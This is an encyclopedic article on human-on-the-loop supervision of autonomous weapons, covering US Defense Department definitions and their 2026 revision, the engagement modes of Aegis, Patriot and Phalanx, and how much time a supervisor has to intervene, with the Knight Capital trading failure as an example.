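# Human-on-the-Loop Supervision of Autonomous Weapons and Other Automated Systems

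## What it means for a human to be on the loop

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system selects and carries out its own actions while a person watches and can stop it. The term is used mainly in the debate about autonomous weapons, where it falls between two others. The example of a single incoming missile shows how the three differ.

A human is *on the loop* when a system acts by default while a person monitors it and can stop or override it. For example, a ship's radar may pick up an object flying low and fast towards the hull, which the ship's computer classifies as a hostile missile and assigns an interceptor to. With a sailor on the loop, the computer fires as soon as it has a firing solution, unless the sailor, who is following the same track on a screen, orders it to hold. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it, so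 the computer would wait for the sailor to press a key before firing. A human is *out of the loop* when the system, once activated, acts with no person able to intervene in time. This would be the case if the sailor had no way to order a hold, or if the computer fired too quickly for the order to take effect.

A ship can have the same radar, launcher and sailor whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. The difference is what happens when the sailor does nothing. With a human in the loop, no interceptor launches if the sailor is distracted, and the missile probably hits. With a human on the loop, the interceptor launches anyway, whether or not the object is really a missile. Air defences such as Aegis and Patriot have worked under this kind of supervision for decades, since well before the debate over what to call it.

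The idea is older than the term. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what he called supervisory control, in which a person sets a computer's goals, monitors it and intervenes occasionally instead of steering continuously. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale of automation. At one step the computer acts if the person approves its choice, and at the next it tells the person in time for them to stop it. The familiar terms for this distinction come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that sorted robotic weapons into in-, on- and out-of-the-loop types. People often forget that the report also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

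### A causal test

A 2026 paper distinguishes constitutive from corrective human involvement by the person's causal role. The default chain is the sequence of events that occurs when nobody steps in. If that chain produces no action, the person's contribution helps to constitute any action that does occur, as with the sailor who must press the key. If the chain produces the action and the person can only prevent or change it, the involvement is corrective and the person is on the loop.

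Suppose a supervisor watches a track for ten seconds, judges that the machine is right and leaves the controls alone, and the system fires. She is on the loop because she could have prevented the shot and the system did not need her in order to fire; it would have fired even if she had been asleep. For purposes of blame, though, perhaps she did approve the shot.

If an operator on shore supervises a vessel's weapon through a radio-linked veto button, she is out of the loop whenever the link fails, whatever the manual calls the system. The weapon still fires by default, and she cannot stop it until the link returns. A weapon that needs approval for each target holds its fire when the link fails, because the approval cannot arrive.

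By this definition, a person who approves every prompt without reading it is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without their click. Yet this person contributes less judgment than an alert supervisor who holds only a veto. It seems better to accept this limit than to call it a flaw in the definition, which identifies a person's place in the chain of causes. Finding out whether that person is thinking takes a different kind of evidence.

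Whether a human is in or on the loop also depends on which action one considers. If a captain switches a ship's defences to automatic in the morning, every shot they fire that day depends on that decision, but the captain has no say over the particular interceptor launched that afternoon. The loop terms are useful when applied to a single engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire to impact. They stop being useful when applied to a whole deployment, because someone always switched the weapon on.

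### The Pentagon's categories

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The United States has its own definitions, which date from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department reissued the directive with changes as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither version uses terms such as "human on the loop".

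The Directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. An on-the-loop weapon is autonomous under these definitions because the machine still selects the targets, even though an operator is watching. Both versions of the Directive treat it as a subclass of autonomous weapons, which the 2012 text called "human-supervised" and the 2023 text calls "operator-supervised".

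A semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated. Its software may find, track and rank targets, choose when to fire and guide the missile home, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A "fire and forget" missile can qualify even if nobody can recall it after launch, provided that procedures make it likely that its seeker will find only the chosen target. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore give its operator less chance to stop an attack under way than a supervised autonomous weapon does.

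Since 2012 the Department of Defense has defined supervised autonomous weapons as those designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including after a system failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators must therefore be able to stop the weapon in time, which is more demanding than simply having a way to stop it. But the department set no figure for unacceptable damage, and the definition arguably allows a system whose operator can stop a series of mistaken shots only after the first has been fired.

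The boundary on the other side is also unclear in some cases. A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the 2023 glossary rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a harder case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected or have begun selecting targets themselves.

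### Human judgment and senior review

The Directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as meaning broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. For example, a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

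On that reading, a weapon with no supervisor can meet the standard if people exercised enough judgment before activating it. The Directive makes approval easier for certain weapons that have a human on the loop, but it does not require the military to keep one on the loop of every autonomous weapon.

An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for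 urgent military need, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons used in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle shot by shot. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited the exemption for supervised weapons to the defence of crewed installations and platforms, and excluded weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 text keeps that exclusion by limiting the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Supervised weapons that select people are not banned, but they must go through senior review. A crewed aircraft is presumably materiel, so an exempt weapon could still attack a target with people inside.

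The Department of Defense widened the exemption in 2023. A weapon may now defend an installation or a crewed platform over a network, without being next to it. Supervised weapons may also defend deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. For these uncrewed craft, the text does not repeat the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Because they carry no crew, the case for quicker approval has to rest on something other than saving the lives of people under attack.

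### Who says "in the loop"

Officials do not always describe the policy this way. A Defense Department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong if being in the loop means approving each engagement, because the Directive does not require that approval and defines an autonomous weapon as a system that engages without it. The official may have meant the decision to deploy, in which case the statement is true, but it would be equally true of a weapon that nobody could stop.

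One academic paper from September 2026 calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous. Under the Directive, that label would move them across the main dividing line, between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and into a category that needs no senior review in any role. Just Security matches the terms more accurately. In its account, in-the-loop weapons correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous category and on-the-loop weapons to the operator-supervised one.

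Even a careful match may not settle what a product is. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. By that account, the human is in the loop, although the drone could operate with less human control. The loop terms describe how a system is used, which a change of settings or orders can quickly alter. The Directive therefore classifies a weapon by the most autonomous mode its designers intend, so a weapon that also has a less autonomous mode still goes through review as an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applies.

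### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that the Directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum also requires that AI in national security be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is close to an on-the-loop standard. It does not require approval of individual actions or state how quickly the correction must take effect.

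The speed of the rewrite worried some in Congress. In a letter a week later, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether anyone had analysed the risks of fielding weapons faster. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for broader definitions that would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

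The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require that systems allow supervision by human operators, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also require monitoring data for the people in charge and records of how the system selected its targets. Taken at face value, the draft would make supervision a general duty rather than a way to avoid senior review.

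How general the requirement is depends on its qualifiers. The House committee drew substantial portions of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Senate version is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In that bill, the duties to allow supervision and termination apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A developer could use those words to argue that supervision was never appropriate for a weapon built to operate beyond radio contact. The bill also protects autonomous interceptors of incoming threats where supervision remains part of the design. The committee's version is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues describe it as giving the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising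 and terminating the use of force.

The presidential deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but by early December no news outlet appears to have reported a new Directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the department's plans for autonomous forces on 2 December without mentioning one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity, although an earlier defence act requires it to brief congressional committees within 30 days of any change. The defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to open debate on it failed 50 to 46, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Whether it has passed since then is unconfirmed. The 2023 Directive therefore remains the latest known text. Under its definitions,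 an on-the-loop weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator must be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

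## Air and missile defence under supervision, and the case for the design

In 1983 the US Navy first fielded Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. A crew can run it with a human in the loop or on the loop and can switch between the two in seconds.

### One engagement through Aegis

Suppose a cruise missile comes over the horizon. The ship's radar detects it and begins a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide the ship's missiles at the same time.

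A computer called Command and Decision then checks the track against "doctrine statements", which the crew sets in advance. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Control Systems* explains that each statement defines automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A hypothetical statement might cover any track that gives no friendly signal and approaches the ship fast and low. The computer determines only whether an object meets the conditions, so it would also count a stray aircraft that met them as a threat.

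If a track matches a kind of threat that the crew has authorised Aegis to fire on automatically, the system prepares a firing solution, assigns a weapon and launches. Before launch, the crew can intervene at the console or use the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that cuts power to the weapons. When the key is turned to red or removed, no missile can launch, whatever command the software sends. After launch, the crew can still press a button that destroys the missile in flight. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the key and the button in its account of a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia.

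Aegis has four settings for firing. In manual, people carry out the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer generates part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to shoot. In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but despite the setting's name, a person must still act before anything fires. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. A crew can apply different settings to different threats at the same time. For example, it might use Auto SM for aircraft, which keeps a person in the loop, and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

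Only the ship's captain may activate doctrine, but the captain can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the doctrine statements months before a deployment. On arrival, the crew turns the key to red and runs the doctrine against the local traffic to check whether any of it would make the ship fire in peacetime. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active.

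Galluch's team ran simulated engagements for the visitor. In manual mode, an engagement took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special launched the missiles within a few seconds. But the key was still on red when the Auto-Special target appeared, and the computer could fire only after an officer turned it to green, so strictly speaking the human was in the loop for that shot. The crew would be on the loop only if they left the key on green, as they presumably would in a heavy raid.

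### Patriot and Phalanx

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two engagement modes, which the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) calls semiautomatic and automatic. It uses "manual" only for a separate setting that governs how the crew identifies targets. In semiautomatic mode, the operators select and engage targets the system has detected and processed. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets itself, while the operators monitor it and can override it. The operators choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so the decision is made at a lower level than on an Aegis ship.

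Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a small crew with an officer who identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant who fires the missile and helps with track information. In automatic mode they have much less to do. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, describes this mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence what the software does. They can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but they cannot tailor the rules as an Aegis crew does.

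When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 1997, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* instructed units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, because operators have so little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

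Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has defended U.S. Navy ships at close range since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the operator can switch on an automatic mode if more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, and that the Navy has used the gun against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Some ships also have software that coordinates several defences. One such program, the Ship Self-Defense System, either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself, according to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

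| System | Mode | What a person does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Manual | Carries out the engagement | In the loop |
| Aegis | Semi-Auto | Decides to fire on a partly automated solution | In the loop |
| Aegis | Auto SM | Takes the final action before firing | In the loop |
| Aegis | Auto-Special | Watches and can stop or abort | On the loop |
| Patriot | Semiautomatic | Selects and engages targets | In the loop |
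| Patriot | Automatic | Watches and can override or abort | On the loop |
| Phalanx | Normal | Controls the gun directly | In the loop |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Activates the mode, then supervises | On the loop |

### The argument for the design

Supporters of on-the-loop defences usually put their case in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Some attacks are too fast, or involve too many weapons, for a person to approve each shot.
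2. In a bounded setting, the machine identifies targets well enough to fire by default.
3. A supervisor notices when the machine is wrong.
4. The supervisor can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The conclusion is that on-the-loop supervision keeps the machine's speed and a human safeguard as well.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defends the design on these grounds. It describes the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot as a way to cope with raids "that would overwhelm human operators", and says both systems can revert quickly to human control. Scharre's *Army of None* emphasises the safeguard more. It describes the person supervising a weapon such as Aegis as "a natural fail-safe against accidents", who can step outside the system's rigid rules, use judgment and stop a failure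 early. Scharre has a stake in the matter, having led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original Directive, as Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) records.

Each premise is necessary for a different reason. If people could approve every shot in time, there would be no reason to prefer a veto to a requirement for consent. If the machine often picked the wrong target, the supervisor would have to intervene constantly, and firing by default would make little sense. The premises about noticing and stopping separate this design from one with no supervisor. If either is false, the system still fires quickly but has no safeguard.

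### Are some attacks too much for case-by-case approval?

The claim combines two problems, the time available for a single shot and the number of shots a crew must handle at the same time, and each needs separate evidence.

When a Patriot crew faces ballistic missiles, the lack of time alone may justify having people supervise engagements instead of approving each one. Hawley spent years warning the Army about automatic mode and severely criticised how it was used, but he accepts this point, calling the engagement process too complex and too short for a person to take part in each decision. Because he is a critic, his view is better evidence than an endorsement from the mode's sponsors.

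For a ship, the difficulty is more often that too much is happening at once. Galluch's crew could fire manually in under a minute, and Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. It becomes harder when the same ten or twelve people are also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. According to CNAS, the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first prompted the American military to automate parts of its air defences.

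A crew might select twelve tracks on the screen and authorise fire on all of them with one press, which would keep a human in the loop for the group. Galluch described something similar, a single button that activates a prepared package of doctrine, but pressing that button authorises fire on whatever later meets the conditions, including tracks that have not yet appeared. Group approval covers only tracks the crew can already see, so it would cope with a single large salvo better than with a stream of new threats. It reduces the range of attacks for which a supervisor with only a veto is the best available choice, but probably does not eliminate that range.

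The premise supports having an automatic mode, but not leaving it on. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* recommends "management by consent" over "management by exception" except when almost no time is available. Under management by consent, a human approves actions in advance, while under management by exception, the human steps in only when something looks wrong. Aegis practice is similar, since Galluch would not activate weapons doctrine without expecting a fight.

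Supervisors can also be too cautious. Hawley calls operators "too closely on-the-loop" when they trust the automation so little that they deny it the freedom it needs in a saturation attack. A supervisor who examines every track is back to approving each shot and loses the speed that automation provides.

### Does the machine identify targets well enough?

Air and missile defence is among the most favourable settings for automated targeting. Few civilians are in the open ocean or the upper atmosphere, and an incoming ballistic missile is fast and follows a path that no airliner flies. The crew is on site, with outside information and a switch within reach, and does not depend on a long radio link that could fail. The automatic mode also runs only briefly, which leaves less time for something unexpected to enter range.

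Such conditions can greatly reduce the risk even without supervision. CAPTOR, an unsupervised mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, sat on the sea floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CNAS rates its risk of striking the wrong target as extremely low because it ignored surface ships, no civilian objects were in the deep water, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

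The same conditions do not always hold within air defence. Patriot took its automatic engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are more kinds of aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. Hawley and his colleagues found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases. The computer's performance against a ballistic missile is therefore little guide to its performance against an aircraft, even with the same radar and launcher.

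"Well enough" also depends on how many chances the system has to be wrong, so a system that is extremely accurate per encounter can still need a safeguard. If there are *N* encounters and each has a probability *p* of a mistaken engagement, the expected number of mistakes is *N* × *p*. More than 60 Patriot batteries deployed for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in its first phase. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 million possible encounters, which is certainly too high because most aircraft never came near most batteries. At that number, an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes, and Patriot did shoot down two friendly aircraft.

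People also misidentify targets, and their mistakes are sometimes worse. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser in a gun battle with Iranian boats, mistook an airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on its normal route and sending its identification signal. CNAS attributes the error to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is plausible, since the crew had the correct information and misread it. But the *Vincennes* was near a commercial airway and an airport that served both civilian and military flights. Where an airliner and an attacker may follow similar paths, a doctrine statement based on speed and direction could cause the same error even if the crew were not confused.

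The evidence supports the premise for ballistic missiles and for sea-skimming missiles in open water. The premise is weaker for aircraft in crowded airspace, where the quality of preparation matters a great deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness is a design problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This argument fits the Patriot of 2003 better than it fits Aegis, because an Aegis captain can rewrite the rules for the Persian Gulf or the western Pacific and test them on arrival.

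### From air defence to drones and ground combat

Defence against small drones is the closest extension of supervised air and missile defence. The threats are numerous and cheap, and shooting one down by mistake kills nobody on board. But a drone over an American base may belong to a hobbyist, and crewed aircraft may share the airspace. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 5 November that tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Legal reviews remain, and the reported provisions concern how quickly units get the equipment, not whether its operators must approve each shot.

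Offensive drones are a much bigger step. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Harpy-type loitering munitions, which search an area for targets, alongside Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems with decades of service. The history is right, but Scharre objects to treating it as a precedent for weapons that hunt alone. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview with the magazine Army AL&T, he compares such a weapon to an Aegis ship that its crew has set to Auto-Special, pointed at enemy territory and abandoned. When Scharre put this idea to Galluch, it was the only question in four hours that the captain could not answer immediately.

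In the 1990s the Pentagon began work on LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let a person supervise the weapon, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

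That weakness is now central to the case for wider autonomy. Horowitz argues that jamming in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can cut off remotely piloted systems, and that a war in the Pacific might have to be fought without reliable communications. His examples include an air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision and can't be recalled after launch, and a future uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers. In both cases a commander has already authorised the use of force, and Horowitz regards that decision as the human judgment that matters. He would rather drop the language of loops.

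This argument is serious, but it doesn't support on-the-loop supervision. No one supervises Horowitz's missile once it leaves the aircraft, so the outcome depends on the commander's decision to send it and the weapon's ability to recognise its target. Scharre worries mainly about how much damage such a weapon can do before a person can next intervene. Different people tend to make different errors, but every copy of a program shares the same flaw, so an autonomous force could make many more errors on its worst day than a human force with the same average error rate.

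Scharre goes further and calls it a red herring to ask whether machines make fewer mistakes than people. That seems too dismissive. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and people made most of those errors. If a machine cut such errors sharply, the lives saved would have to be weighed against the risk of a rarer but larger failure. However, the Afghan figures do not show that a machine would have done better in the same situations, and much of the dispute depends on whether it would have.

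Vincent reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon aims for its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly, cheaply and at scale. The reported mission statement does not specify any form of supervision, and a person's veto can become less effective as they have to watch more uncrewed weapons.

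Ground combat has almost none of the conditions that help an air-defence computer. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters at one position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the sources, but he still opposes letting a machine decide. A child crouched by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgment about intent and context, which more data and computing power will not supply.

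His own story supports both sides, as he partly concedes. A trained leader with air support and good communications was in the loop, and the wrong people were still shot. The episode most directly supports giving the person who decides better information. The stronger claim, that machines are structurally unable to judge such scenes, needs more than examples of difficult scenes, because a system that cannot explain a child's intentions might still make fewer fatal errors than exhausted soldiers do. Nobody has shown that a system does so under fire, against enemies who are trying to deceive it, so for now the burden of proof lies with those who would let it shoot.

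Ramos and Horowitz agree more than their titles suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Horowitz thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight unless AI improves substantially. They disagree about whether the limits on the ground are permanent, and may also disagree about what kind of oversight would be enough. Ramos objects to any weapon that attacks without direct human authorisation, which a supervisor with only a veto does not provide. On his view, even a constantly supervised machine needs a human in the loop in close combat.

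## Whether the supervisor has time to intervene

A veto is a safeguard only if it takes effect before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is also the Directive's test for a supervised weapon. The intervention window runs from the first sign of a wrong engagement to the last moment at which a command can still stop it. Within that window, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to step in, and give the command, and the command must take effect. If these steps take longer than the window, the human is out of the loop for that engagement, even with a working switch within reach.

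Pressing the switch is the quick part of intervening. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, says people take about half a second to move in response to a signal they see. That is the minimum for someone who is already watching for the signal and knows what to do about it.

Diagnosis can take far longer. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes several accidents in which trained people struggled to understand a complex system. When the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze in 2009, the pilots recognised the problem within 11 seconds but kept misreading the aircraft's behaviour until it crashed. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to trace the source of their strange instrument readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to find a valve that had stuck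 open.

An air-defence supervisor faces a narrower question, usually whether a track is really a missile, and can sometimes act without answering it. If stopping the system would do little harm, a suspicion is enough to justify it. On a quiet day, an Aegis officer can turn the key to red and sort out the problem afterwards. During a raid, doing so leaves the ship without its missiles, so the officer needs to be surer, and that takes time.

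### Before launch and after it

A supervisor can veto a shot before launch, or abort it in flight if the weapon allows that, as Aegis and Patriot missiles do. A Phalanx operator can cease fire but can't stop shells already in the air. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, needs nothing further from its operator after launch and flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy also homes in on radars but can search for more than two and a half hours, and Scharre warns that its operators may be unable to recall it.

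An operator can still abort an attack seconds before impact. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Nine seconds was enough for someone who was already looking at the right picture and had control of the weapon, but a supervisor following a dozen tracks has neither advantage.

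### A missile over the horizon

The figures in this example are illustrative. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. With heights in metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile. An antenna 20 metres up first sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second it takes 31 seconds.

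The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose that the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a firm track, that the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out, and that its interceptor averages 600 metres per second. Once the track is firm, the crew has about 57 seconds to launch against the slower missile and about 7 seconds against the faster one. If twelve of the slower missiles appeared together, a person checking them one by one would have under 5 seconds for each.

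An on-the-loop system would normally fire before the last useful moment, so the supervisor may have only a few seconds to veto the launch. The supervisor can still abort while the interceptor is in flight. If the ship fires as soon as the track is firm, the flight lasts about 27 seconds against the slower missile and 12 against the faster one. Designers could delay the launch to give the supervisor longer, but the ship might then lose its chance of a second shot if the first missed.

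The supervisor has much more time when the object is really an airliner. At 10,000 metres, an airliner comes over the same radar's horizon at about 430 kilometres, and at 250 metres per second it would take almost half an hour to reach the ship. Few radars would use all of that range, but a shortage of time is a poor explanation for shooting down such an aircraft unless the system misclassified it late. The supervisor has the least time when a friendly aircraft is flying low or an object appears suddenly at close range.

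Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, considers time-limited vetoes unacceptable in principle. *Towards a Principle for the Human Supervisory Control of Robot Weapons* (2014) sets out his five levels of control, which run from a person who deliberates before every attack to a program that attacks with no human involved. At the fourth level, the program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack. Sharkey argues that a short countdown leaves the person no time to consider doubts, and that letting the attack go ahead unless someone objects undermines the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. His objection is strong for weapons that attack people but much weaker for a ship's defences in open water, where the target is probably a missile and the crew may die if nobody fires.

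### How damage grows with delay

Even a late halt can prevent further mistakes. A faulty system that makes *r* wrong engagements a minute will make about *r* × *t* of them if the supervisor stops it after *t* minutes, unless it runs out of ammunition first. A launcher that fires every five seconds will fire about four times if someone halts it after 20 seconds. Ten launchers with the same fault will fire about 40 times in that period, and someone has to halt each of them.

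Scharre calls the harm a system can do before correction its "damage potential". It depends on the weapon's destructive power, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, as well as on how long correction takes. He argues that militaries should add it up across all systems of one type in operation, because a shared flaw could make many of them fail in the same way before anyone halts them. He also credits Patriot's crews with preventing many more mistaken shootdowns after the two in 2003. He thinks the conditions behind one of them would probably have recurred, so a Patriot that nobody could stop might have hit more friendly aircraft. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible that supervision can prevent further mistakes even when a veto comes too late to stop the first.

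One example of rapid repetition comes from finance. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began using new code in the router that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. An old, defective function on that server kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

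Knight's staff were on the loop throughout. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. In the hour and a half before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error in the router, but nobody acted on them. While the bad orders continued, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which triggered the old function on those servers too.

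Knight's staff had 45 minutes, a long time by the standards of missile defence, but they spent it looking for the cause. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause was, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to an automatic control. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, and would have passed the limit in about a second if they had built up evenly.

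### Limits that do not wait for a person

Knight's experience supports letting the machine stop itself, a common reply to the timing problem. After the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes, US regulators pursued "circuit breakers" that halt trading if prices fall too fast. A weapon could have a cap on shots per minute, or a rule that stops it after an unexpected result. Such measures reduce *r*, or shorten *t* without waiting for anyone to notice.

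Automatic caps and halts are harder to use in war. A cap on firing that is low enough to contain a malfunction might also take effect during a saturation attack, when the crew most needs rapid fire. An enemy who learned what triggers an automatic halt could trigger it deliberately. Scharre adds that a battle has no equivalent of the stock market regulator, who can halt trading for everyone.

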